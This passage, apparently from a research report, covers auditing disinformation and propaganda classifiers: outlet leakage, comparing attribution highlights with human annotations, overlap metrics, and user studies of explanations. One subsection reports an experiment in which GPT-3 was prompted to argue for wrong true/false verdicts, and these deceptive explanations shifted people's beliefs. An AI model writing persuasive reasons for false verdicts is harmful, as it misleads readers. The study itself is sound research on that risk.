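The first step in checking whether a classifier relies on outlets is to assign each outlet entirely to the training, validation or test set. Sites that belong to the same operation or republish each other's articles, such as RRN and War on Fakes, should go in the same set. Because Zhou and colleagues' results varied so much, it is worth repeating the check with at least five different assignments and reporting the range.

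Researchers should compare a classifier's accuracy with trivial baselines before interpreting it. One baseline should always give the more common answer, another should use only metadata such as the article's category, and a third can be a plain word-count model. In Verma's collection, the category field alone gives a perfect score, because genuine and fake articles have no categories in common. Reporting the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly would have exposed the problem with the hybrid model immediately.

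The next step is to mask the outlets' names in the test articles, including abbreviations, web addresses, datelines and requests to subscribe, and rerun the existing classifier. If the arms article's score falls from 0.88 to 0.45 without its outlet's name, the verdict depended on the name. Substituting another outlet's name helps show whether the classifier reacts to the original outlet or just to the gap.

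The final step is to compare the explanations before and after masking, using articles that contained a name. If the explanations now attribute the score to "said", weekday names or image captions, the classifier is probably relying on house style instead. If they attribute it to "puppet regime", the classifier may have learned something about rhetoric, but the phrase could also be a habit of particular propaganda sites. One way to check is to insert the phrase into articles from outlets that never use it and see whether the score rises there too.

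## Comparing the marked passages with human judgements of manipulative language

Suppose an auditor masks the outlet's name, the arms article still scores high, and the explanation marks "puppet regime". An editor will want to know whether people also find that phrase manipulative. To answer this for more than one article, researchers need texts in which people have marked the manipulative phrases without seeing a classifier's output.

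### How people mark persuasion techniques

The best-known collection of this kind is the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. It has 451 news articles, more than four fifths of them from outlets that a ratings site lists as propagandistic. Professional annotators marked every phrase that used one of 18 persuasion techniques. Three of the techniques, with invented sentences about the arms vote, are:

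| Technique | What it does | Invented sentence | Phrase to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives the target a label that the audience hates or admires | "The puppet regime asked for more weapons." | "puppet regime" |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | "Can anyone still believe this minister?" | The whole sentence |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones | "Either we stop the deliveries or we go to war." | The whole sentence |

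Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that a reader can recognise from the article alone. They excluded the omission of inconvenient facts, for example, because an annotator would need other sources to notice it.

Professionals annotated the corpus, partly because learning 18 definitions takes time and partly because ordinary readers in early trials tended to miss propaganda that agreed with their own views. The professionals spent 395 hours on the work and marked 7,485 phrases. Just over half of these are loaded language or name calling, and only 15 are straw man arguments. A comparison that uses this corpus therefore mostly tests whether an explanation finds emotive words and insults rather than bad arguments.

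### How far the annotators agree

Two annotators marked each article independently. They then went through all the marks with a third person, the consolidator, and settled on a final version. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, which suits this task because annotators have to decide both where a phrase is and which technique it uses:

γ = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

Here D_observed is the disorder between two sets of marks. Software pairs the marks to minimise disorder, counting shifted boundaries, different labels and unpaired marks. D_expected is the disorder expected by chance. A gamma of 1 means the marks are identical, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

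| Comparison | Phrases only | Phrases and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of annotators | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second pair of annotators | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final version | 0.42–0.76 | 0.39–0.74 |

A gamma of 0.30 means that the disorder between the annotators was 70% of what chance would produce, not that they agreed on 30% of the phrases. That is a lot of disorder for trained professionals. Each annotator had helped to write the final version, so the higher figures in the last row don't show that independent readers came to agree. The same is true of the average of 0.6 that *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports for the enlarged corpus of 536 articles.

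Most of the disagreement came from phrases that one annotator had missed, not from different labels for the same phrase. In the first stage, 11,122 marks came from only one of the two annotators, and 5,921 of these remained in the final version. If Da San Martino and colleagues counted these marks in the same way as the 7,485 phrases in the final version, about four in five of those phrases had originally been missed by one annotator.

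Disagreement between annotators limits any comparison with a classifier in two ways. First, if an explanation marks a phrase that the annotators left unmarked, they may have overlooked it. Second, no explanation can agree closely with two people who disagree with each other, so a score well below 1 may be as good as a second person would get. Researchers should therefore report how well one annotator matches another, using the same measure they use for the explanation.

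People agree more on some other tasks. DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.62 to 0.85 for marked evidence in six collections, including 0.71 for film reviews. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.84 on the words that make a review positive or negative, but only 0.46 for hate speech. The 0.84 is probably too high, because two people were checking words that a language model had proposed. These numbers are not directly comparable with gamma, but they suggest that manipulation is harder to agree on than sentiment.

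People often disagree about short texts too. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked three people to choose the main technique in each of 355 propaganda tweets from a list of 14. All three chose the same one for only 7.6% of the tweets. With three broad groups of techniques instead, they all agreed on 27.9%. The annotators disagreed partly because many tweets used several techniques and they had to pick one.

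Sahitaj and colleagues then had a language model propose phrases and labels before people chose their own, and they agreed more often. I would expect this even if the labels got no better, because people who see the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer. Comparing a classifier's explanation with these labels also partly compares two models.

Comparing whole sentences is a simpler remedy because it avoids disputes about where a phrase ends. *When Agents Persuade* reports that a detector of six common techniques improved from an F1 score of 0.30 to 0.82 when it only had to decide whether a sentence contained a technique.

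### Measuring the overlap

For example, in the sentence "The puppet regime has sold out its own people again," an annotator marks "puppet regime" as name calling and "sold out its own people" as loaded language, seven of the ten words in total. An attribution method ranks the words, from highest to lowest, as "puppet", "regime", "again", "sold", "people", "out", "own", "its", "has", "The", and the display highlights the top four.

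Three of the four highlighted words are among the annotator's seven. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/7, so

token F1 = 2 × 3 / (4 + 7) = 0.55

Intersection over union divides the shared words by all the words that either side marked:

IoU = 3 / (4 + 7 − 3) = 0.38

DeYoung and colleagues also apply IoU to whole phrases, counting a highlighted phrase as correct if its IoU with a marked phrase is above 0.5. "Puppet regime" is correct, with an IoU of 1, but "sold" has an IoU of only 1/5 with "sold out its own people", and "again" matches nothing. One of the three highlighted phrases is correct and one of the two marked phrases is found, so F1 is 0.40.

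Other measures use the whole ranking. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) rewards a method for placing marked words near the top, wherever the display draws the line. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The results for the example, next to the average for words in random order, are:

| Measure | This explanation | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, top four words | 0.55 | 0.51 |
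| IoU, top four words | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| AUPRC | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0 |

An AUPRC of 0.87 is only slightly better than random order would score, because the annotator marked most of the sentence. The annotator's yes-or-no marks also limit the rank correlation. They leave seven words tied for first place, so even an explanation that ranked all seven above the other three would score only 0.80. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) breaks some of these ties by ranking words by the share of three annotators who chose them.

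The cut-off for highlighting words also affects IoU. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) highlights every word whose attribution is at or above the median. In the example, this rule adds "people" and raises IoU from 0.38 to 0.50, although the attributions are unchanged. In an article where people marked 5% of the words, the rule would highlight about half the text, so IoU could not exceed 0.10.

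The instructions given to annotators affect how closely an attribution method appears to match human judgement. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) scored five attribution methods against text that people had marked under seven sets of instructions. Integrated gradients scored from 0.34 to 0.47. It beat the plain gradient method under some instructions and lost to it under others, so which method is "closer to human judgement" may depend on the wording of the task.

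Word overlap also ignores how phrases work together. In "Either we stop the deliveries or we go to war", the manipulation lies in pairing the two options, which a list of important words can't show. Sun tested explanations that link pairs of words or phrases in a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. These explanations matched people's reasoning better than lists of single words did, but the best agreement on the pairs was only 57.4%, with a BERT classifier.

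### Why overlap measures plausibility

High overlap between the marked passages and human judgements is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. A tool that ignored the classifier and highlighted every word on a list of insults would overlap well with the human marks. Its score would be the same whether the classifier was good, read only the outlet's name, or had random weights.

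A low overlap, however, may mean that the explanation is faithful and the classifier is bad. If the arms article got its score from the outlet's name, a faithful explanation marks the name and has no overlap with the annotator's phrases. An auditor who rejected the explanation for its low overlap would discard the most useful finding. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

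There is some evidence that the words people mark differ from the words a model relies on. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) masked words that people had marked and words that language models had given as reasons for their answers. Masking the words chosen by the models affected the models' answers at least as much as masking the words chosen by people.

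The removal test helps to interpret a low overlap between the marked passages and those people judge manipulative. If removing the marked passages sharply lowers the classifier's score, the classifier probably relies on something people don't regard as manipulative.

### A direct comparison on propaganda

Few studies have compared a propaganda classifier's attributions directly with the phrases people marked. One that comes close is *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, in which Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to decide whether sentences from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus contain propaganda. They took the words with the highest attention weights, in about the proportion that annotators had marked, and compared them with the annotators' phrases:

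| How the words were chosen | Token F1 | F1 of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, no marked phrases in training | 0.274 | 0.658 |
| Attention trained to follow marked phrases | 0.342 | 0.671 |
| Separate tagging layer trained on marked phrases | 0.410–0.415 | 0.641–0.658 |

Pruthi and colleagues don't report a random baseline, but the corpus statistics are enough for a rough estimate. The 7,485 phrases average 47 characters and the 451 articles average 5,587, so marked phrases cover at most about 14% of the text. Choosing 14% of the words at random would give a token F1 of about 0.14. By that estimate, the attention weights did about twice as well as chance.

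In the last row, even a system trained to reproduce the annotators' marks, using marked phrases for 5% of the sentences, reached only about 0.41. Some of the gap between attention, which scored 0.274, and people therefore reflects how hard the marks are to predict. Given the doubts about attention described earlier, the low score could also come from the classifier, from attention as a way of explaining it, or from both. Running SHAP or LIME on the same sentences, along with the removal tests, would help to separate these causes.

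Pruthi and colleagues avoid some of this by aiming for evidence, which lets a person check the verdict quickly, rather than an explanation, which gives the model's reasons. In the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", "horror" may be what made a classifier predict a negative review, since horror films tend to get lower ratings, but no expert would mark it as the reason the review is negative. A fact-checker may well prefer evidence, but a publisher who wants to know why a classifier flagged an article needs the explanation. Training attention to follow human marks makes it look better as evidence but doesn't by itself make it more faithful to the model's reasons.

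### OBSINFOX and labels for whole articles

Marked passages can't be compared word by word with human judgements when people have labelled only whole articles. This is true of OBSINFOX, a collection of 100 French articles from 17 unreliable outlets that Icard and colleagues published in 2024, before the 11-label experiment on war propaganda. Eight annotators read the articles without seeing the web addresses and answered yes or no for each of 11 labels.

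Agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.47. Every label averaged above 0.5 on the |2x − 1| scale described earlier, compared with the 0.27 expected if eight people chose by coin toss. Agreement was highest for "Facts" and lowest for "Insinuation", so comparisons between explanations and human judgements of indirect manipulation should be made cautiously.

The labels also overlap in ways that matter for an explanation:

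- 86% of the "Fake News" judgements also carried "Subjective", but only 54% of the "Subjective" judgements carried "Fake News". Since 38% of all judgements carried "Fake News", these figures imply that about 45% of the others carried "Subjective". Opinionated language was therefore about twice as common in articles judged fake, but an explanation that finds it has found something that is also common elsewhere.
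- 59% of the "Fake News" judgements carried "False Information". The guide defined fake news as containing a false or exaggerated fact, so annotators could apply the label to exaggeration alone.
- 96% of the "False Information" judgements carried "Fake News". By the guide's definitions this should have been 100%, so even annotators who had agreed the definitions in advance sometimes broke them.

Icard and colleagues compared a readable tool's scores with human judgements of whole articles. The opinion score from VAGO-N correlated at 0.34 with the label "Subjective" and at 0.20 with "Fake News", which wasn't statistically significant.

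Icard and colleagues chose the collection's 100 articles using a word-frequency classifier, which predicted that 49 were fake news and 51 were not. Its predictions matched the annotators' majority only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A faithful explanation of that classifier should therefore have had low agreement with the annotators.

### Marked phrases with written reasons

Two collections from 2026 combine marked phrases with explanations of why a phrase is propaganda. The larger is *ProBel*, by Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), with 21,097 Arabic and 26,637 English texts, mostly from news. (Another table in the paper gives a smaller English training set, which would make the English total 25,335.) At least two people marked each text for 23 techniques, and an expert settled the differences. Gamma was 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English, but these figures compare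 each annotator with the final version, so they are comparable to the older corpus's 0.42–0.76, not to the 0.30–0.34.

Kmainasi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter language model on all the tasks in both languages:

| Task | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text propaganda? (macro-F1) | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Which phrases, and which techniques? (F1 with credit for partial overlap) | 0.411 | 0.241 |

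The model was much better at classifying texts than at marking manipulative phrases. A model trained only to classify texts couldn't mark phrase boundaries accurately, and one trained only to mark phrases got worse at classification. The two abilities are evidently somewhat separate, so one can't assume that the phrases a model marks produced its classification.

The written reasons in *ProBel* need the same caution. An OpenAI model wrote them after seeing the final labels and marked phrases. They justify the annotators' decision but don't show why any classifier reached its own. A system that learns to write similar text will produce plausible reasons, and Kmainasi and colleagues score its output by how closely it resembles the reference text.

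The Indian collection began with *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles*, for which Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,266 articles about a disputed citizenship law and the farmers' protests. The articles came from five outlets ranging from left to right, and annotators labelled each article pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral. In 2026 Afroz and colleagues added the 3,922 marked phrases, covering 20 techniques. Pairs of annotators reached an average overlap F1 of 0.63, but on only 20 articles with 46 phrases, and the researchers had chosen those articles to include difficult cases.

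What annotators mark differs a good deal between collections. The Indian articles average about three marked phrases each, while those in the older Propaganda Techniques Corpus average nearly 17. Loaded language makes up 34% of the marked phrases in the older corpus and 9% in the Indian one. The most common category in the Indian articles is "smears", which the older corpus doesn't have. Some of these differences must come from the articles themselves, but the same explanation could probably score quite differently depending on which team's guidelines the annotators had followed.

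In the Indian study, the reasons come from the model being tested rather than from people. Afroz and colleagues have it write its reasoning, mark the phrases and then try again with other examples of reasoning in the prompt. They keep a new version only if its phrases match the annotators' marks better. This favours reasoning that helps reproduce human marks, which is useful for finding propaganda but doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful. On the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, their best prompted version scored 0.200, compared with 0.235 for a fine-tuned model.

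Technique detectors are already used as a kind of explanation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences containing any of 23 techniques. Its detector scores 41.8 out of 100 on micro-F1 and 23.7 on macro-F1, which gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones. The highlights describe the article, with a fair number of mistakes, but they wouldn't explain the score of a different model that had flagged it as disinformation.

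### Two detectors of biased news

In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used SHAP to compare two transformers that label news sentences as biased or neutral. Biased news isn't the same as disinformation, but the models' errors are relevant to highlighting emotive language. The first model, bias-detector, wrongly flagged 37 neutral sentences. The second, a RoBERTa model adapted to the subject before its final training, wrongly flagged only 12, but it found fewer of the biased sentences, with a recall of 0.70 against 0.80.

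Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% (37 of 237) and 5.7% (12 of 212), but these are shares of the sentences chosen for the SHAP analysis. That sample included every false positive but at most 100 correctly flagged sentences and 100 correctly left unflagged, so the rates depend on those caps. With 50 of each instead of 100, the first rate would have been 27%.

One can recover the real rates from the other published figures. If P is the precision, the number of correct flags for bias-detector is

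37 × P / (1 − P) = 37 × 0.9237 / 0.0763 ≈ 448

Recall is 0.8014, so the test set has 448 / 0.8014 ≈ 559 biased sentences, of which the model missed 111. Together with the 37 false positives that makes 148 errors. The accuracy of 85.2% means that errors are 14.8% of the total, so there are 1,000 sentences, 441 of them neutral. The same steps work for the second model:

| | bias-detector | Adapted RoBERTa |
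|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences found, of 559 | 448 | 394 |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |
| Neutral sentences wrongly flagged, of 441 | 37 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| All errors | 148 | 177 |

The second model therefore made 68% fewer false positives, slightly more than the 63% reduction Ghosh reports. Ghosh also ran McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same examples, and took the result (p = 0.017) as evidence that the difference in false positives was real. But the test covered all errors, and bias-detector made fewer errors overall. Applied to the neutral sentences alone, the test gives p < 0.001 however many false positives the two models share, so Ghosh's conclusion holds even though the published test doesn't support it. The second model may have made fewer false positives only because it flags fewer sentences in general. Raising the first model's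 threshold would also have reduced its false positives, and Ghosh doesn't compare the models at equal recall.

The attributions from bias-detector were stronger on its false positives than on the biased sentences it flagged correctly, while those from the adapted RoBERTa were weaker on false positives. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector has strong but misleading evidence for its mistakes. This result is a good reason for an editor not to take vivid highlighting as a sign that the verdict is right.

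This measure doesn't clearly show stronger evidence for bias, though, because Ghosh averaged the absolute SHAP values of the words in each sentence, which counts words that weigh against the verdict as well as words that support it. "Said" and "Tuesday" were among the strongest words in bias-detector's false positives, and both pushed the prediction towards "neutral", the correct answer. Sentence length could matter too, because the same total spread over fewer words gives a higher average. Adding up only the positive values and comparing sentences of similar length would better test whether the evidence for bias was stronger.

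The individual words are easier to interpret. "Illegal" pushed bias-detector towards "biased" both in sentences it flagged correctly and in ones it flagged wrongly. Judgemental and emotional words dominated its strongest attributions in both groups, in nearly the same proportions. Readers would find such highlights plausible in either group, so plausibility couldn't help them spot the mistakes.

Ghosh could have compared the highlights with the words people marked. The sentences come from BABE, a collection of 3,700 sentences that experts labelled for bias. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) notes that the experts marked individual words as well as sentences, with an agreement of 0.40. The overlap would need separate averages for correct flags and false positives, because a sentence the experts consider neutral may have no marked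 words. An explanation that correctly shows the model's reliance on "illegal" would then score zero.

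## Showing the explanations to fact-checkers and readers

A highlight can match human judgement without helping people assess an article. Suppose the display marks "puppet regime" in the arms article and every editor agrees that the phrase is manipulative. The editors may still judge the article no better than before, or they may accept a wrong verdict from the classifier because the marked phrase seems to justify it. Testing this requires an experiment that separately measures how accurately people judge articles, how much they trust the system, how fast they work, and how often they follow a wrong verdict, which researchers call over-reliance.

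### Separating the explanation from the verdict

People who see an explanation also see the classifier's verdict, which can change their minds on its own. Comparing them with people who had no help from AI therefore measures the combined effect of the verdict and the explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation alone, researchers need to show two groups the same verdicts and only one group the explanations.

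Even then, overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose an explanation simply makes people agree with the verdict more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the classifier is right about a share p of the articles and agreement rises by d, accuracy changes by

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If an explanation makes people agree with a classifier 10 percentage points more often, equally for right and wrong verdicts, and the classifier is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by 5 points even though they are no better at noticing errors. The same rise in agreement adds nothing when the classifier is right half the time. Researchers should therefore report agreement with right and wrong verdicts separately. A good explanation makes people follow more of the right verdicts, fewer of the wrong ones, or both.

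### Highlights and written reasons

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested two kinds of explanation on 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, then saw an AI system's rating and could revise their own. The system was simulated, and the researchers made two of its eight ratings wrong on purpose. They divided the participants at random into three groups:

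- **Verdict only:** the system's rating, with the item's source and date.
- **Highlights:** the same, plus yellow marks on claims worth checking, cyan marks on emotional language, and a readability grade.
- **Written reasons:** the same as the first group, plus a short text explaining why the item was true or false.

| | Accuracy before seeing the rating | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
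| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Simulated AI system alone | 0.75 | – |

Only the crowdworkers improved significantly. These averages include the verdict-only group, so they don't show what the explanations added. Some of the gain could also come from reconsidering the items, because nobody re-rated them without first seeing the system's rating.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written reasons helped the crowdworkers, who then did about as well as the journalists. They base this on the gap between the two, which was not significant with written reasons (p = 0.32). But it wasn't significant with the verdict alone either (p = 0.06), and each group had only about ten journalists. Comparing crowdworkers who saw written reasons with those who saw only the verdict would be much more convincing, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

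The effect on trust is clearer. Crowdworkers trusted the system more with either kind of explanation than with the verdict alone. In the final questionnaire, journalists also reported more trust, though the trust ratings they gave after each item were not significantly higher.

To measure reliance, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the system's rating. Someone who went from 40 to 60 when the system's rating was 80 had moved halfway. Both groups moved less towards the wrong ratings than towards the right ones, and the journalists resisted the wrong ones better. Still, both groups became less accurate on the two wrongly rated items. These were clear cases, chosen to make the errors easier to notice, so over-reliance could be worse on harder articles. Schmitt and colleagues attribute over-reliance to written reasons, but the tests they describe compare kinds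 of news item, not versions of the display, so they can't show whether the verdict alone would have misled people just as much.

People also made all of these explanations. The researchers placed the highlights by hand, and the written reasons drew on the work of professional fact-checkers. The results therefore apply to carefully prepared explanations, not to the highlights that SHAP or LIME would produce for a real classifier, which might include punctuation and weekday names.

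*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Berlin and Karlsruhe, reports on the same experiment. The test statistics are identical, so the paper is not independent confirmation. It adds that accuracy varied more from person to person with written reasons, although the median was higher. It also reports that 20.3% of the verdict-only group wanted to know how the system had reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those shown highlights and 8.3% of those shown written reasons.

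### Explanations that lowered agreement

People evidently want explanations, but a separate experiment in Karlsruhe found little benefit from providing them. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, showed draft designs to eight users, all of whom found it helpful to see the passages that the system treated as signs of disinformation. The researchers then built three versions of an online discussion about vaccines in which the system had flagged two of the six comments. The first version showed only the flags. The second added an explanation that opened on request, and the third also gave a confidence score.

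The 344 participants each saw one version and answered on scales from 1 to 7. The median answers were:

| | Flag only | Explanation | Explanation and confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Usability | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.40 |
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Agreement with the flags | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The explanations made no significant difference to understandability or usability. Bezzaoui and colleagues describe the drop in trust from the first version to the second as significant, but their results table lists an adjusted p-value of 0.14. The table is probably wrong, because the reported test statistic (Z = 2.71) gives p = 0.007, or 0.02 after adjusting for three comparisons. The drop was no longer significant once they accounted for age, gender and other characteristics, so the evidence that explanations reduced trust is weak.

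The drop in agreement is better supported, since it remained after the same adjustment. It could mean that people examined the flags more critically, which would be useful if some flags were wrong. If both flags were right, though, the explanations made people's judgements worse. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The trust results differ from those of Schmitt and colleagues, who found that explanations raised trust. The participants, texts and explanations all differed, so it is hard to say why. But the eight users' enthusiasm for marked passages was a poor guide to how the larger group responded.

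### Written arguments for false verdicts

A written argument can bring in facts from outside the article, true or invented, and link them to the verdict, whereas a highlight can only mark words already in the article. This can make the argument more informative but also harder to check. If a classifier wrongly flags the arms article, a highlight on "puppet regime" leaves readers to decide whether an insult makes the report false, but a written argument could include the false claim that parliament never held the vote.

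Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured the effect of such arguments. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Of the participants, 289 saw only verdicts and 300 also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024). The researchers prompted GPT-3 to complete "This is true because…" or "This is false because…", even when that answer was wrong.

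This design isolates the explanation, because both groups saw wrong verdicts and only one saw arguments for them. The reported effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale, were:

| Headline | Wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| False, but the AI called it true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, but the AI called it false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

All four effects were significant. The sizes in the second row are uncertain because the regression includes interaction terms. If that row gives the difference between the effects on true and false headlines, the full effects on true headlines would be −1.01 and −0.40. Either way, a wrong verdict did more harm when it came with an argument.

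Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may partly reflect what people believed beforehand. Someone who already thinks a false headline is probably false can't move much further toward disbelief but has plenty of room to move toward belief.

The logic of the explanation affected how much people believed false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. "This is true because the official record shows 312 votes in favour" is valid for a headline reporting that count, even if the record actually shows a different one. "This is true because the government has long supported arms deliveries" is invalid because the vote could still have gone the other way. For false headlines that the AI labelled true, belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid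 explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02), about as much as a written reason had added on average. For true headlines that the AI labelled false, the difference was similar (0.31) but not significant.

Checking the logic therefore offers some protection, but not against a valid argument built on invented facts. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading one.

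The explanations came from GPT-3, which is long out of date, and the researchers selected the most relevant ones. Current models write much more fluently, so their wrong verdicts might well come with more persuasive arguments.

### Giving people the evidence

One possible remedy is to let people check the argument against its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

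| | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (last column) barely changed, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so a small rise in over-reliance remains possible.

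Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open every document. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group without one. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions noticeably better or worse. They may have saved time, but the researchers don't report whether they did. Researchers in this area generally give speed little attention. Schmitt and colleagues asked participants whether the display would help them work faster but didn't time them.

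Other results are mixed too. Sun cites a 2022 study by Epstein and colleagues in which explaining how a fake-news labelling system worked made people less willing to share false articles, but didn't make them trust the labels more. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment in which highlighting influential words didn't affect how true people thought a story was or whether they would share it, but did make them rely more on wrong predictions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes a similar problem with long written explanations, which people tend to believe without checking closely.

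*Show Me the Work* also reports interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. They wanted explanations to trace the system's reasoning, point to specific evidence, and show what was uncertain or missing. The interviews didn't test whether such explanations would improve the participants' work, but they suggest that highlights alone aren't enough for professionals, because highlights don't help them check the claim.

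### What to put on the screen

None of these experiments compared different numbers of marked passages, so any limit is a matter of judgement. Schmitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which more detailed explanations helped people understand a fact-checking system but took more time and attention, and Bezzaoui and colleagues recommend short explanations that open on request. Marking two or three sentences per article seems a reasonable default, with the rest shown when the reader clicks. The display should mark only sentences that pass the removal test, and show a notice if none do.

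The label on a highlight also matters, because readers may assume a marked sentence is false. "Raised the score" accurately describes an attribution, but "misleading" is a judgement the classifier may never have made. Claims that need checking should have a different colour, as in Schmitt and colleagues' display, because the sentence that raised the score is often not the one a fact-checker should look up.

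Counter-evidence can mean text that lowered the score, such as the vote count in the arms article, or outside evidence about the claims. Showing the text that lowered the score would make clear that the classifier's response was mixed, though these experiments didn't test that. Showing outside evidence has more support, since Warren and colleagues' participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. The display should keep such documents separate from the highlights, because a classifier that takes only the article as input doesn't use them.

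Outside documents should also name their sources. Warren and colleagues left the names out to avoid bias, and some participants looked for other clues, such as whether a document contained statistics. Readers will also want to see the article's own outlet, since about 69% of the answers in *Beyond Transparency* on how people judge reliability mentioned the source's reputation. But showing the outlet needs more care, because if the classifier has learned to recognise outlets, a reader who distrusts the outlet and then sees a high score may count the same evidence twice.

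A bare percentage is a poor way to state uncertainty. In one of Warren and colleagues' examples, a claim is labelled false "with 31% certainty", which sounds as if the claim is more likely to be true. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Favoring high-certainty verdicts couldn't help them in this experiment, because the researchers had made both kinds equally likely to be right. A classifier whose confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy would mislead people in the same way.

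For a score of 0.88, a more useful display would show how often the classifier was right about articles with similar scores from outlets it hadn't seen in training. It should also define "right". If the labels came from outlet ratings, a figure of 80% means that four in five such articles came from outlets rated unreliable, not that four in five were false.

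## Using the explanations in an audit of a news classifier

A display can only show how often the classifier was right about similar articles if somebody has tested it on many of them. Such tests are part of an audit, a systematic check of what people claim about a system. Different claims need different evidence. Loth (2026), in *Dissertation Submitted*, describes a map that links each claim about a disinformation campaign to the observations that would support it, and separates direct evidence from substitutes and from what nobody has observed. A similar list for a news classifier might begin like this:

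| Claim | What an explanation contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flagged this article because of this passage | Picks out the passage | The score without the passage, compared with the score after removing random text |
| It flags outlets of one political leaning more often for similar text | Suggests cues to test | Error rates by leaning, and article pairs that differ only in the outlet |
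| It responds to manipulation and not to topic | Suggests phrases and topic words to test | Articles that vary manipulation and topic separately |

An explanation can largely support the first claim, because it concerns a single decision and the auditor can check it with a few more runs. Explanations can't establish the second claim, even if the explanation for every article is faithful. Suppose a right-leaning outlet's name adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the score. The name would seldom rank among the top three passages, but it would raise a score of 0.45 to 0.52, which is enough to flag the article at a threshold of 0.5. This small effect on each article would still produce many extra flags.

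The training data can't prove any of these claims either, since a classifier may not learn every pattern in its data. But the data is the best evidence of why the classifier learned a cue, which developers need to know to fix the classifier.

### Error rates by political leaning

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, trained a misinformation classifier on a large collection of articles with outlet labels and estimated its accuracy for outlets of different leanings. Converted into flagging rates, their estimates are:

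| Outlet's rating | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (flags are errors) | 13.8% | 7.1% | 21.0% |
| Questionable (flags are correct) | 53.9% missed, 46.1% flagged | 53.9% missed, 46.1% flagged | 69.1% missed, 30.9% flagged |

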